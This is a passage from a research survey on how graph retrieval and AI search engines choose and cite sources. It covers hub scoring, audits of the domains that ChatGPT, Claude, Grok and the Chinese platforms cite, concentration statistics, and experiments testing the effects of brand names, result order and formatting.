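Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PAGE-RAG*, therefore build a small graph from the results for each question. They summarize the problem as "connectivity is not support". Their example asks where the composer of the film *Interstellar* was born. A path through Hans Zimmer, the composer, leads to the answer, while one through the director, Christopher Nolan, is just as well connected but useless. They score each link as

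score = α·relevance + β·reliability + γ·specificity − δ·hubness − η·noise

Relevance measures word overlap with the question, and reliability reflects the confidence in the link and the number of source documents that support it. Specificity is high when the linking entity is rare among the retrieved sentences. Hubness is the number of retrieved sentences that mention the entity, divided by the highest such number for any linking entity. If Graz appears in 30 sentences, more than any other linking entity, its hubness is 1, and a guesthouse that appears in two has a hubness of about 0.07. The noise term penalizes weak links, and the other letters are weights.

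A local count can penalize the entity that connects the evidence. If the search works well, many retrieved sentences will mention Hans Zimmer, so the relevance term has to offset his high hubness.

Without the scoring, PAGE-RAG's average answer F1 fell from 65.0 to 50.6, below the 58.0 of an ordinary retriever with no graph. But this test removed the relevance, reliability and specificity terms along with the hub penalty, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed by itself. When Deng and colleagues added PAGE-RAG to HippoRAG 2, the average rose only from 57.7 to 59.5. PAGE-RAG also records the source sentence and entity behind each link, but this record alone doesn't establish whether they explain the final answer.

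### Using hubs instead of avoiding them

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Dual-Hypergraph Indexing*. They argue that facts extracted from separate passages remain isolated, and that hubs are a good place to bring them together. Their system scores each entity's importance by averaging five measures, including its number of links and its number of different neighbours. It then ranks the entities by score and selects those above the largest drop, up to 20% of all entities. A language model summarises all the facts linked to each selected entity, and the system retrieves these summaries along with individual facts.

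Sun and colleagues cap each measure at its 90th percentile to limit the influence of very generic entities. The cap prevents an extreme hub from scoring far above the others, but doesn't exclude the hub. Austria, for example, would still get the maximum score on any measure where it exceeds the cap.

The system also builds chains of facts that share entities and follow the order of the text. Here it does restrict hubs, by rejecting any chain in which one entity appears in at least two thirds of the facts. Otherwise, a chain meant to show a sequence of events could just be a list of facts about the same entity.

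On a benchmark with documents from several fields, the full system scored 83.18 out of 100. It scored 81.74 without the hub summaries and 82.25 without the chains, while a language model with no retrieval scored 79.30. The hub summaries seem to help somewhat. However, a language model assigned these scores for qualities such as comprehensiveness, logic and readability. The scores don't measure whether the system found every necessary passage, so they can't be compared with CatRAG's results.

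The two approaches suit different questions. Explaining how tourism in Austria has changed requires facts from many places, which a summary organised around Austria could bring together. That summary would mostly add irrelevant text if the question were who designed one building in Graz, because the answer depends on a short chain of particular facts.

Some questions can only be answered by following specific links through a hub. To find which Nobel laureates attended the École Normale Supérieure, the search must use the link to the Nobel Prize, because it separates the laureates from the other graduates. A heavy penalty on hubs could block that link, and a summary of the Nobel Prize might leave out most of the laureates. One option is to remove the penalty for hubs named in the question.

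To check whether a penalty on hubs suits a particular system, an auditor can divide the test questions by whether the required path passes through one of the most connected 1% of nodes. With the penalty, the system should retrieve the full path more often than before for questions that don't need a hub. If it retrieves the full path less often for questions that do need one, the penalty is too strong or needs an exemption.

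## Measuring which sources AI search relies on

Someone who runs a vector index or a knowledge graph can inspect every item in it. An outsider studying ChatGPT or Gemini can't, and has to work from the pages that its searches return and its answers cite. A sound measurement has five steps:

1. Collect questions that real users asked, because the subject largely determines which sites appear.
2. Record the pages that a search returns separately from the pages that the answer cites. A site that dominates the returned pages owes this to the queries or the search engine. If it dominates only the cited pages, the language model's choice is the likelier cause.
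3. Count by page, by domain and by owner.
4. Ask each question several times, because the same question can bring up different pages.
5. Put the same questions to an ordinary search engine for comparison.

None of the audits described here takes all five steps.

### Donated conversations

Amani and colleagues go furthest with the first two. Their participants used their rights under EU data protection law to obtain their own chat histories, then donated them. The collection holds 171,264 conversations from 613 users, but 84% are from ChatGPT, and the agents searched the web in only about 6% of turns (a turn is one prompt and its reply). The researchers also gave 1,000 prompts to all four companies' models, but they took these prompts from the ChatGPT histories and sent them through APIs, the interfaces that programmers use.

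| | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a search, user data | 42,273 | 1,696 | 3,004 | 1,730 |
| Pages returned per answer, user data | 28.4 | 16.6 | 40.7 | 14.4 |
| Pages cited per answer, user data | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Returned pages that the answer cited, user data | 13.3% | 19.9% | 1.8% | 34.1% |
| Returned pages that the answer cited, API | 10.6% | 39.7% | 25.5% | not available |

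ChatGPT and DeepSeek cited similar numbers of pages per answer. DeepSeek's citation rate is higher mainly because its searches returned half as many pages as ChatGPT's, so the rate does not measure how selective a model is.

The rate also depends on the interface and the model version. Grok's rate was 14 times as high through the API as in the user data, so an audit run through an API may not reflect what users of the app see. ChatGPT's rate fell from 18.6% with GPT-4.1 to 7.8% with GPT-5.2.

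In the user data, ten domains supplied 21.3% of the pages returned on ChatGPT and 32.3% of those on Grok. Through the API, the shares were 47.8% and 29%. ChatGPT's API figure is based on only 4,940 results for 140 prompts, compared with 1.2 million results in the user data. A small set of prompts covers few subjects, so ten domains can more easily supply a large share of the results, but the API may also search differently.

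Reddit and YouTube were the leading domains on ChatGPT and Grok, while programming sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow led on Claude. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform, was prominent only on DeepSeek. Amani and colleagues say that Reddit and YouTube were absent from Claude's search, but their appendix lists both among the sites that dominate on all four platforms.

Domains also differed in the API test, where every model received the same prompts, so users' interests can't be the whole explanation, although Claude's users may ask more programming questions. Popularity can't be the whole explanation either, because a search engine that returned only the most visited sites would produce much the same list on every platform.

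### Popular domains among the citations

As the opening section mentioned, cited pages came from domains with higher Tranco ranks than returned pages did. This shows that the cited pages' domains were more popular, but not that the pages were more accurate. Tranco ranks whole domains, so an unread Reddit thread gets the same rank as one with a million readers.

The comparison can't isolate the model's own preference for popular domains, because their pages may also appear higher in the search results. A model that tends to cite the first results will then cite popular domains even if their names don't affect its choice. An auditor can check for this by comparing cited and uncited pages at the same position in the results. Experiments that change a page's name or position give stronger evidence.

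About 5% of the pages ChatGPT cited were missing from the recorded search results, so Amani and colleagues attribute them to the model's memory. These pages came from even higher-ranked domains than the pages found through search, and the great majority were from Wikipedia. A search engine's ranking can't explain that preference, unless the chat histories left out some of the results.

### Pages that are used but not cited, or cited but not used

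Citations are an imperfect guide to which pages shaped an answer. Amani and colleagues found that 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by uncited search results, and another 15% to 20% or more had no support in any of the pages. Even when a page supports a claim, the model may have already known the fact, so these figures can't establish which claims came from the pages.

Citation counts also often overstate how much an answer relies on a source. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 160,860 citations from four Chinese platforms. On the two platforms that place citation marks in the text, 39.3% of the listed sources had no mark anywhere in the answer. Across all four, a language model judged 55.1% of citations to be nominal, meaning the answer used little or nothing identifiable from the page. A popular site could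 therefore top a citation count while contributing little to the answers.

Amani and colleagues also had language models score the factuality of individual claims from 1 to 5. They used a different judge for each platform, so scores can be compared only within a platform.

| Support for the claim, user data | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The citation next to it | 3.47 | 3.92 | 4.40 | 4.17 |
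| Another cited page | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.35 | 4.31 |
| A returned but uncited page | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.16 |
| None found | 2.84 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.92 |

Claims without support scored lowest on every platform, though Claude's sample was too small to establish the difference. Claims based on uncited pages scored almost as well as those with a citation beside them. The gap was wider for GPT-5.3-chat in the API test, at 2.88 compared with 3.47.

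Small differences in the factuality scores deserve little weight, because when three people scored 30 whole answers on the same scale, their agreement was no better than chance (a weighted kappa of 0.005). The scores also aren't broken down by domain, so they can't show whether claims from popular sites are more accurate.

### Page, domain or owner

The choice of unit can change which source ranks first. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 queries about politics, health and the environment. The queries came from people who had used AI search systems or a climate chatbot. The answers cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 domains.

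Wikipedia was the most cited domain, with 1,189 citations, and PubMed Central (PMC), an archive of biomedical papers, came second with 1,078. But the US National Library of Medicine runs both PMC and PubMed, which had another 138, so counting by owner puts the library ahead of Wikipedia, with 1,216 citations. The US federal government, which includes the library, owns seven of the 25 most cited domains. Together they received 7.9% of all citations, more than twice Wikipedia's 3.6%.

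That last grouping is misleading for some purposes. Almost half of the government's citations are to PMC and PubMed, which collect work by researchers worldwide. An auditor checking whether answers draw on independent evidence should count those papers by author or journal. Counting by owner is more useful for finding out who could take the material offline or change it, and counting by page shows how far an error on one page could spread.

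The list also depends on which questions were asked. About 39% of the queries concerned the environment, which helps explain why the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UN's climate panel rank so high, though they would hardly appear in a sample of questions about hotels.

### Is a more even spread better?

For the four engines combined, the Gini coefficient for domains was 0.68. The 25 most cited domains received 23.8% of citations, while 59.1% of domains appeared only once. The engines differed considerably. The last column of the table shows the share of cited pages that a detector judged to be AI-generated.

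| | Gini coefficient | Share of the engine's top 25 domains | AI-generated pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.65 | 29.9% | 7.3% |
| Gemini | 0.60 | 27.9% | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 31.6% | 9.4% |
| Copilot | 0.49 | 15.6% | 27.8% |

ChatGPT had the highest Gini coefficient, but Perplexity gave the largest share of its citations to its top 25 domains. Copilot spread its citations most evenly and cited AI-generated pages most often. This suggests that low concentration is not a reliable sign of quality, although four engines are too few to establish a general pattern and an AI-generated page may be accurate. Some obscure sites are careful local sources, like the Graz disability association's list, but others publish mass-produced text. On one site that Copilot often cited for environmental questions, the detector classified every page as AI-generated.

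### Two versions of the same product

Zhen and colleagues, who work for a company that monitors AI search, asked 614 questions three times each on both the website and the app of four platforms. They wrote the questions themselves, so the sample doesn't represent what users ask. The study's strength is that it compares the same questions at several levels of detail.

The Jaccard coefficient measures the agreement between two lists of sources. It is the number of sources the lists share divided by the number that appear in either. If the website and the app each cite ten domains and five are the same, the coefficient is 5/15, or 0.33.

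| Overlap between website and app | By page | By domain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Doubao | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Tencent Yuanbao | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Qwen | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The pages used by Doubao's website and app overlap less than those used by DeepSeek's, but the domains overlap equally. Doubao's website and app evidently take different articles from the same sites more often than DeepSeek's do. Qwen's website and app had almost no pages in common.

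These figures probably include some random variation between runs. Zhen and colleagues reduced this variation by pooling the three runs before comparing, but they don't report the overlap between repeated runs on the same version, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the interface. Repeated research reports can also differ in their sources, which matters to anyone auditing them.

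Concentration varied just as widely. On the Doubao app, the top domain received 28.6% of the citations and the Herfindahl index was 0.094, which gives an effective number of sources of about 11. On DeepSeek, the top domain received about 5% and the effective number was about 100.

Zhen and colleagues link Doubao's figure to the video platform Douyin. ByteDance owns both. Doubao may favour Douyin because they share an owner, because Douyin is popular, or because ByteDance can search it more easily. Counting sources by owner at least shows the connection.

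Citations can also be highly concentrated across all questions without individual answers relying on one site. For 95.3% of the questions, the most cited domain had less than 30% of the citations. It had at least half for only 0.8%, typically questions with one definite answer, such as a manufacturer's official telephone number, where relying on one source is often right.

Zhen and colleagues also scored each site's prominence in ordinary search, using measures such as how many of its pages the search engine Baidu had indexed. Answers made heavy use of about 16% of the cited pages from sites in the lowest range of scores and 14% of those from sites in the highest. Among cited pages, the site's prominence hardly affected how much of a page's content the answer used. The data contain only cited pages, so they can't show whether prominence helps a page to be cited.

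### Reporting agents that lean on Wikipedia

In *Robo-Reporters*, Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2026) gave 50 journalism tasks to four agent designs, and Wikipedia was the most cited domain for every design. All four ran Claude Sonnet 4 with the same search tools. One design used a single model for the whole task, and LangChain followed a fixed sequence of steps. CrewAI divided the work among a researcher, a writer and an editor, while AutoGPT repeated its work until the result passed its own quality check.

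The last column of the table is the highest Gini coefficient possible with that number of citations and domains.

| | Citations per task | Different domains | Wikipedia's share | Gini coefficient | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 4.2 | 139 | 10.4% | 0.300 | 0.34 |
| AutoGPT | 3.5 | 117 | 20.3% | 0.319 | 0.33 |
| LangChain | 3.0 | 104 | 16.1% | 0.281 | 0.30 |
| CrewAI | 2.5 | 94 | 20.2% | 0.237 | 0.25 |

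CrewAI has the lowest Gini coefficient, which Kraishan and colleagues interpret as a relatively equal distribution of citations. But it used the fewest domains and took a fifth of its citations from Wikipedia. It made only about 125 citations across 94 domains. Each domain must have at least one, which leaves about 31. Even if all of those went to one domain, the Gini coefficient would be only 0.25. All four designs have coefficients close to the highest possible for their numbers of citations and domains, so the coefficient mostly reflects how few citations they made.

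For the same reason, these figures can't be compared with the 0.68 from the audit of four engines, which counted about 32,700 citations and had a limit of about 0.77. An auditor can compare two systems fairly by drawing the same number of citations at random from each before calculating the coefficient. The auditor should also report the top domain's share.

The different Wikipedia shares suggest that an agent's design affects its choice of sources, even with the same model and tools. But each design attempted each task only once. With about 125 citations, a share of 20% has a margin of error of at least 7 percentage points, so the difference between 16% and 20% could easily be chance.

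Only the single-model design recorded every page it consulted. It consulted 15 sources per task on average and cited 4.2. It cited 64% of the high-authority sources it consulted, 42% of general news sources and 18% of personal blogs. All the agents had a tool for assessing credibility, so this preference could come from the tool, the instructions or the model. The other frameworks handled searches internally without logging them, so the same rates can't be calculated for them.

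### News sources

The share of citations that go to news sites depends heavily on the questions asked. News outlets supplied 45% to 52% of the reporting agents' citations and 28.8% of those in the Chinese audit. In the audit of four engines, only two news organisations, the Guardian and PBS, reached the top 25, and together they received 1.1% of all citations.

A larger study from 2025, *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, covers more than 366,000 citations that systems by OpenAI, Perplexity and Google made to news and other sources. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that the study found the providers chose different sources but had similar patterns of concentration. Two systems can therefore have the same Gini coefficient while citing different outlets, so an audit of news citations should also report how many of the leading outlets the systems have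 in common.

### The missing comparison with ordinary search

Amani and colleagues, Allaham and Diakopoulos, and Zhen and colleagues measured which sites AI search uses. They did not put the same questions to an ordinary search engine, so their figures don't show whether AI search favours popular sites more than ordinary search does.

Existing comparisons measure somewhat different things. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* found Google's referrals more concentrated than ChatGPT's, but referrals also depend on which links people click. Tannenbaum reports that Grossman and colleagues (2026) found little overlap between the sources in Google Search, Google's AI Overviews (AI-written summaries above the search results) and Gemini. Low overlap doesn't show which system relies more on popular sources.

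Ordinary search is also becoming harder to separate from AI search. Grossman and colleagues, as cited by Zhen and colleagues, found that AI Overviews appeared for about 51.5% of representative queries. An auditor should therefore record the ordinary links separately from the AI summary on the same page. The auditor should also account for the number of pages compared, since a hundred search results would look more diverse than four AI citations just because the list is longer.

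Running the ordinary search twice, once with the user's question and once with the agent's queries, helps show where a preference for certain sites comes from. Suppose a user asks about hotels in Graz. If the user's question returns many small sites but the agent's queries return mostly booking sites on the same search engine, the agent's wording caused the difference. If both searches return small sites but the answer cites only booking sites, the preference comes from either the agent's own search engine or its choice among the results.

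### Scientific references recalled from memory

When someone asks a model for papers on a subject, it may search for them or recall them from training. These cases need separate tests because a model can't recall a paper it didn't learn about in training, even if it would cite that paper when a search returned it.

*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) describes experiments by Algaba and colleagues (2025) in which language models generated reference lists. The models strongly favoured highly cited papers, along with recent papers, short titles and prestigious journals. They amplified a tendency that human authors already have.

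A later test gives less support than its abstract suggests. In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude and GLM for 50 important papers in each of four areas of AI. The abstract reports a tendency towards papers with more citations, but the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than those on a benchmark list of important papers.

Neither statement settles the matter. The researchers chose the benchmark partly by citation count, so almost any other list would average fewer citations. They also treated every recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as false, which removed little-cited papers from the comparison. A better benchmark would be all relevant papers on a subject, whatever their citation counts.

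*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) tested how accurately GPT-4.1 recalled papers without search. The model suggested five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 described papers that don't exist.

Accuracy rose with citation count. On a scale from 0 to 2, references above the median of 818 citations scored 1.25 on average, and the others scored 0.73. Part of this gap may come from the method, because a paper that doesn't exist has no citations and also scores 0. If Niimi placed all 17 nonexistent papers in the lower group, the real papers in that group would average about 1.09, and the gap would shrink from 0.52 to 0.16.

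The stronger evidence comes from the real papers alone. Niimi measured how similar each generated reference was to the true one and found that this similarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count. The model reproduced references almost word for word for papers with more than roughly 1,200 citations. A likely explanation is that highly cited papers appear more often in the training data.

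Discarding faulty references can make a model's preference for famous papers look stronger than it is. Suppose a model tries to recommend ten famous and ten obscure papers, but recalls only nine of the famous ones and three of the obscure ones correctly. If a researcher discards the faulty references, 75% of the remaining papers are famous, compared with half of those the model tried to recommend. The effect on a user is much the same as that of a real preference, since the obscure papers are missing or hard to trace. But better recall or a search tool would fix the recall problem, while a real preference could persist.

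### Scientific references found by search

None of these experiments tests references found by search. Algaba and colleagues had models generate the reference lists, Niimi excluded search, and Tian and colleagues don't describe a search tool. The results therefore don't show that a research agent with access to a paper database favours highly cited work to the same degree.

He's own experiment comes closer to such a test. Models received the title and abstract of an article and chose the most relevant references from a list of 20 to 48 real ones. Because they didn't have to recall references, made-up papers couldn't distort the result. The experiment varied only the gender suggested by the authors' names, so it provides no evidence about citation counts, but the same design would work for testing their effect.

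For an agent that searches, the auditor should log every paper the database returns, with its citation count and position. The returned papers may already be highly cited, because a database can rank papers partly by their citations. To account for this, the auditor should compare the papers the agent cites with those it passes over at similar positions, with similar relevance and age, since older papers have had more time to collect citations. Even then, a model may recognise a famous title from its training, and this can influence which papers it cites even though it doesn't need to recall them from memory.

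## Separating popularity from relevance by experiment

An AI search system may cite popular sites more often than obscure ones because their pages are better, because search engines rank those pages higher, or because the language model favours names that appear often in its training data. These advantages tend to occur together, because a good page attracts links and links raise its rank. Amani and colleagues found that cited pages come from more popular domains than the pages returned by search, which is compatible with all three explanations.

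### How comparing websites misleads

For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. Most of the questions were about home internet in the US, and a smaller set was about niche business software. In the larger set, pages with a frequently asked questions (FAQ) block had 18.1% more citations than pages without one. But when Chen and Koudas compared only pages on the same website, those with an FAQ block had 3.4% fewer citations, a difference that could be due to chance.

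This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Suppose a booking site has ten pages with 20 citations each, and a disability association has ten pages with 5 citations each. Eight of the booking site's pages have an FAQ block, but only two of the association's do. Pages with a block then average 17 citations and pages without one average 8, although the block makes no difference on either site.

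Popularity can mislead in the same way. Websites that scored one standard deviation higher on measures of authority, such as Tranco rank, had 21% to 30% more citations. After Chen and Koudas controlled for how many of each website's pages were cited, the difference turned slightly negative. The higher-scoring websites had more pages cited, but not more citations per page. That could mean the engines favour them, or that large websites cover more questions.

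Chen and Koudas also reran the questions through the ChatGPT and Gemini APIs, where they could see the searches. All 22,315 pages that ChatGPT cited were among its search results. How often a page appeared in these results, and how often it appeared near the top, explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT citations between pages of the same website. The page's properties, such as its wording and layout, explained 2.8%. Both relevance and popularity could contribute to the 32%, because this analysis doesn't show why the search returned a page.

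An experiment can separate the explanations by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same:

- Changing only the name on a page tests whether the model favours certain names.
- Changing only the order of the results tests whether a high place wins citations by itself.
- Changing only the presentation tests the effect of layout and style.

### Popular brands in 19,200 answers

Monaco and colleagues ran an audit and an experiment. For the audit, they wrote 80 questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty, based on Italian search keywords that named no brand. They put each question to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar, with web search off and on. They asked each question alone and after each of three short descriptions of a buyer, and repeated every combination ten times. This produced 19,200 answers, in which 1,176 brands appeared often enough to analyse.

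The engines mentioned and cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Each tenfold increase in Google searches for a brand's name was associated with 0.87 more mentions per 100 answers with search off and 0.89 more with search on, a difference well within what chance could produce.

Web search didn't reduce the advantage of popular brands overall, but the direction of its effect varied by topic. For GPT, the slope rose from 0.71 to 1.52 on insurance questions when search was on, but fell from 0.70 to 0.54 on travel questions. Gemini searched in only 44% of the calls where search was available, which dilutes any effect of search on its results. In the calls where it did search, its slope was 0.95, compared with 1.34 with search off. However, Gemini chose when to search, so the two figures may cover different kinds of question.

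As the opening section described, GPT often names popular brands from memory in its first search query, which can help them keep their advantage.

Chen and Koudas found the same pattern in ChatGPT. They first asked its model, with search off, which brands it would recommend for each question. When the model later searched, it included a brand in its queries in 67% of cases if it had recommended that brand earlier and in 11% if it hadn't. The pattern depends on how much information the model has about the brands. For home internet, 28% of its queries contained a brand the user hadn't named, compared with 3% for the niche software, whose makers the model had little information about.

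Models draw brand names from search results as well as from memory. Monaco and colleagues found that when two answers to the same question came from similar searches, they tended to mention the same brands. For GPT, 95.5% of the brands mentioned appeared in at least one of the returned pages.

Describing the buyer weakened the advantage of popular brands. The slope was 0.98 without a description and between 0.80 and 0.89 with one, although one of the three reductions could be due to chance. A stated budget may make the engine match brands to the buyer instead of listing the best-known ones.

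The audit can't show that popularity caused the mentions. A popular brand may sell more kinds of products and so be a good answer to more questions. Monaco and colleagues had no independent list of the brands that suited each question.

### Changing only the name

In the experiment by Monaco and colleagues described in the opening section, four models ranked five product pages, one of which had changed names, including the brand, product and web address. The experiment used 24 of the audit's questions, with search off. It presented the pages in ten balanced orders so that no page gained from its position. With repeats and several rewritten versions of the text, this produced 38,400 rankings.

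| Change of name on the page | Places gained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From an invented brand and product to the real ones | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.69 |
| From an invented brand to the real one, with an invented product | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.51 |
| From an invented product to the real one, with the real brand | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| From an invented brand to a lesser-known real one, with an invented product | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
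| From a lesser-known real brand to a better-known one, with an invented product | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.22 |

The opening section's distinction between familiarity and fame is based on the last two rows. The better-known brands typically had about 240 times as many monthly Google searches as the lesser-known ones, so the last row should show a clear gain if popularity alone raised a page's rank.

The interval in the last row is wide, so a modest popularity effect remains possible. In another 9,600 rankings, the better-known and lesser-known brands appeared with their own real products, which made the pages more natural. The difference between them was −0.02 places, again too small to distinguish from zero.

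Monaco and colleagues took the lesser-known brands from the answers in the audit, so these brands were not obscure to the engines. A real brand that no model has learned about, such as a family guesthouse in Graz, could fare as badly as an invented one, but the experiment didn't include any brands of that kind.

The questions were in Italian and concerned products and services, and the pages came from companies' own websites, so the results may not apply to news or scientific papers. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models' preferences among news sources vary more than those among shops or publication venues, and that they change with context. Ranking an unknown insurer lower can also be sensible, since the buyer needs the company to still exist when a claim arises.

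### When a name breaks a tie

How much a name affects a model's choice depends on how else the options differ. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

That dominance disappeared once an invented brand had slightly better specifications. Chu and Hou estimate that a customer rating 0.075 stars higher was enough for the invented brand to be chosen half the time. With the smallest rating advantage tested, Claude chose the invented brand in 22% of trials, compared with 92% for GPT and 83% for Gemini.

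Across all their ranking trials, brand explained 1.2% of the variation and product specifications explained 82.4%. These shares depend on how much the researchers varied the specifications, so they don't measure how much brands matter in ordinary shopping. But the experiment explains how a name can determine every choice in one test and move a page by less than half a place in another. The pages that Monaco and colleagues used differed in many ways besides the name.

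Chen and Koudas tested how brand and publisher names affect product rankings by GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. They wrote product descriptions of similar length from the brands' own pages, then showed or hid the brand names. Showing the names changed how often each product reached the top three. This change was 2.1 times as large as the change from repeating an identical prompt for ChatGPT's model, and 3.3 times as large for Gemini's. Showing the names of the publishers whose reviews accompanied the products had smaller effects, 1.3 and 1.6 times the change from repeating a prompt.

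Showing a company's name could hurt a large brand and help a small one. With ChatGPT's model, the large internet provider Spectrum lost 33 percentage points when its name appeared, while Loopio, a niche software company, gained 16. Chen and Koudas attribute Spectrum's loss to the model associating it with cable, since the questions were about fibre internet. Even when the prompt stated that the names were random, the same description reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

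As in the results of Monaco and colleagues, a name affects the ranking when the content is the same, but greater fame doesn't reliably help. What the model has learned about a brand can raise or lower its rank.

### Missing information and better products

A site's name affects an agent's choice more when the page leaves out relevant facts. In a shopping test by Song and colleagues, agents chose between two products that met the same requirements, one from a site they favoured and one from a site they avoided. Adding the same suitable price to both descriptions made all five models choose the favoured site's product less often, by 2.8 to 28.3 percentage points. Telling them that the web address had nothing to do with the price changed the rate by at most 1.3 points. An operator who wants to reduce the effect should therefore supply the missing facts rather than rely on an instruction.

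An agent's preference for a site can also outweigh a better match to the request. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent selected the worse item in 68% of cases. When the sites were reversed, it selected the worse item in 2% of cases.

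These pairs came from ordinary search results, so the items could have differed in ways the list of requirements did not cover. To measure how much of the gap between favoured and avoided sites was due to the name, the researchers hid site names and web addresses, then restored them. The gap grew by about 12 percentage points on average, mostly when they restored the web address.

### Changing only the order

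Popular pages may also owe some of their citations to ranking high in search results. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested the effect of position with a GPT-5.4 agent that ran its own searches to answer 129 everyday questions. Each search returned five pages. The agent cited 85.1% of the pages it first saw at the top of the results and 42.8% of those it first saw in fifth place.

To measure how much of this gap came from position, the researchers found pairs of pages from the same search that supported the same fact. They swapped the two pages, kept the rest of the recorded search unchanged, and had the model write a new answer. In 113 pairs, the higher position raised a page's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 14.9), but this was one of 16 secondary tests and was not significant after correction for multiple testing. In a separate set of 56 pairs,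 the estimated effect was 0.0 points (interval −5.4 to 5.4).

The swaps don't show exactly how much of the 42.3-point gap is due to position and how much to relevance, because they moved pages by about two places on average, not four, and both pages in a pair were relevant, unlike many pages in the full results. In the first set, ten pairs that swapped first and fifth place showed an effect of 30 points, but nine such pairs in the second set showed none. Most of the observed gap probably reflects differences between the pages rather than their order.

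Chen and Koudas found a clearer order effect in one of the two models they tested. They showed each model eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated each source through all eight positions. ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, a difference of 17.6 points before rounding. For Gemini's model, the difference was −0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero.

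Both experiments suggest that the raw gap between high and low positions greatly overstates the effect of order. The findings differ on whether a smaller effect remains, and the results for ChatGPT and Gemini show that this depends on the model. An auditor should therefore repeat the test for each model.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, lists position and relevance as the two most robust influences on citation. Part of its evidence comes from *What Gets Cited* (2026), in which Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar ran 252,000 trials on six models. They gave the model two sources with invented brand names in each trial and recorded which one it cited first. When only the order of the sources differed, the models almost always cited the earlier one first.

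This is compatible with the small effects above. About 86% of the answers that Vishwakarma and colleagues collected contained only one web address, so even a slight preference for the first source could decide which one was cited. In *CITECHOICE*, answers typically cited six pages, and a page counted if the model cited it anywhere. Order, like a brand name, seems to matter most when the model must choose one of several equally good options.

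Answer accuracy may depend on order even less than citations do. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found that position had only a marginal effect on accuracy with realistic search results. Good retrievers place misleading passages near the top along with helpful ones, so a model that favours certain positions gives extra weight to both.

### Changing only the presentation

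Large publishers may also format their pages better. Selvam and Ghosh had a language model rewrite one page of each pair twice, once as continuous prose and once with headings and lists, keeping the facts the same and the length similar. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer (interval 0.20 to 0.84). The other page in the pair lost almost no citations, and the total number of citations didn't rise.

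The effect on whether the model cited the page at all was less certain, at 4.5 percentage points with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4. Structure therefore seems to do more to increase citations of pages the model already uses than to bring new pages into the answer. In an audit that counts every citation mark, good formatting could look like a preference for a large publisher. Counting each source once per answer reduces this risk.

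The two versions also differed somewhat in wording, so the result doesn't isolate layout. In a stricter test, Selvam and Ghosh kept every word in order and only put each sentence on its own line as a list item. This raised the chance of a citation by 6.7 points across all pairs. But for 30 groups of questions that they ran twice, the effect was −1.7 points the first time and −8.3 the second. Lists alone evidently don't reliably increase citations.

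Other experiments found little benefit from presentation. Monaco and colleagues rewrote their product pages to be better structured, more fluent or more authoritative without changing any facts, and the pages gained only 0.02 places on average. Vishwakarma and colleagues found no consistent effect of formatting on which source the models cited first. Neither study measured the number of citations per source, so their results are compatible with *CITECHOICE*.

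Changing the claims on a page has a much larger effect than changing their presentation. When Chu and Hou added authoritative claims, such as invented clinical trials, to an unknown brand's description, that brand beat the real one in 73.3% of trials, up from about 4%. An experiment on presentation therefore needs a check that the rewriting added no new claims, or it will measure the effect of apparent evidence instead.

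### The noise floor

A model can also cite different pages when its input stays the same. Selvam and Ghosh regenerated 120 answers from identical inputs, and whether the page was cited changed in 15% of them. So if an auditor swaps the names for 100 questions and the decision changes in 15, the swap may have had no effect. The direction of the changes is more informative. If 13 of the 15 favoured the famous name, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

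Random variation between repeated answers caused an estimated 45% of the variance in the effects measured with one answer per condition, and real differences between groups of questions caused the rest. Generating five answers per condition would cut the random part to a fifth and the margin of error by about 20%. Using five times as many independent questions would cut the margin by about 55%, because it averages out both kinds of variation. For a fixed number of answers, adding questions is therefore better than repeating them, although some repeats are needed to measure the random variation.

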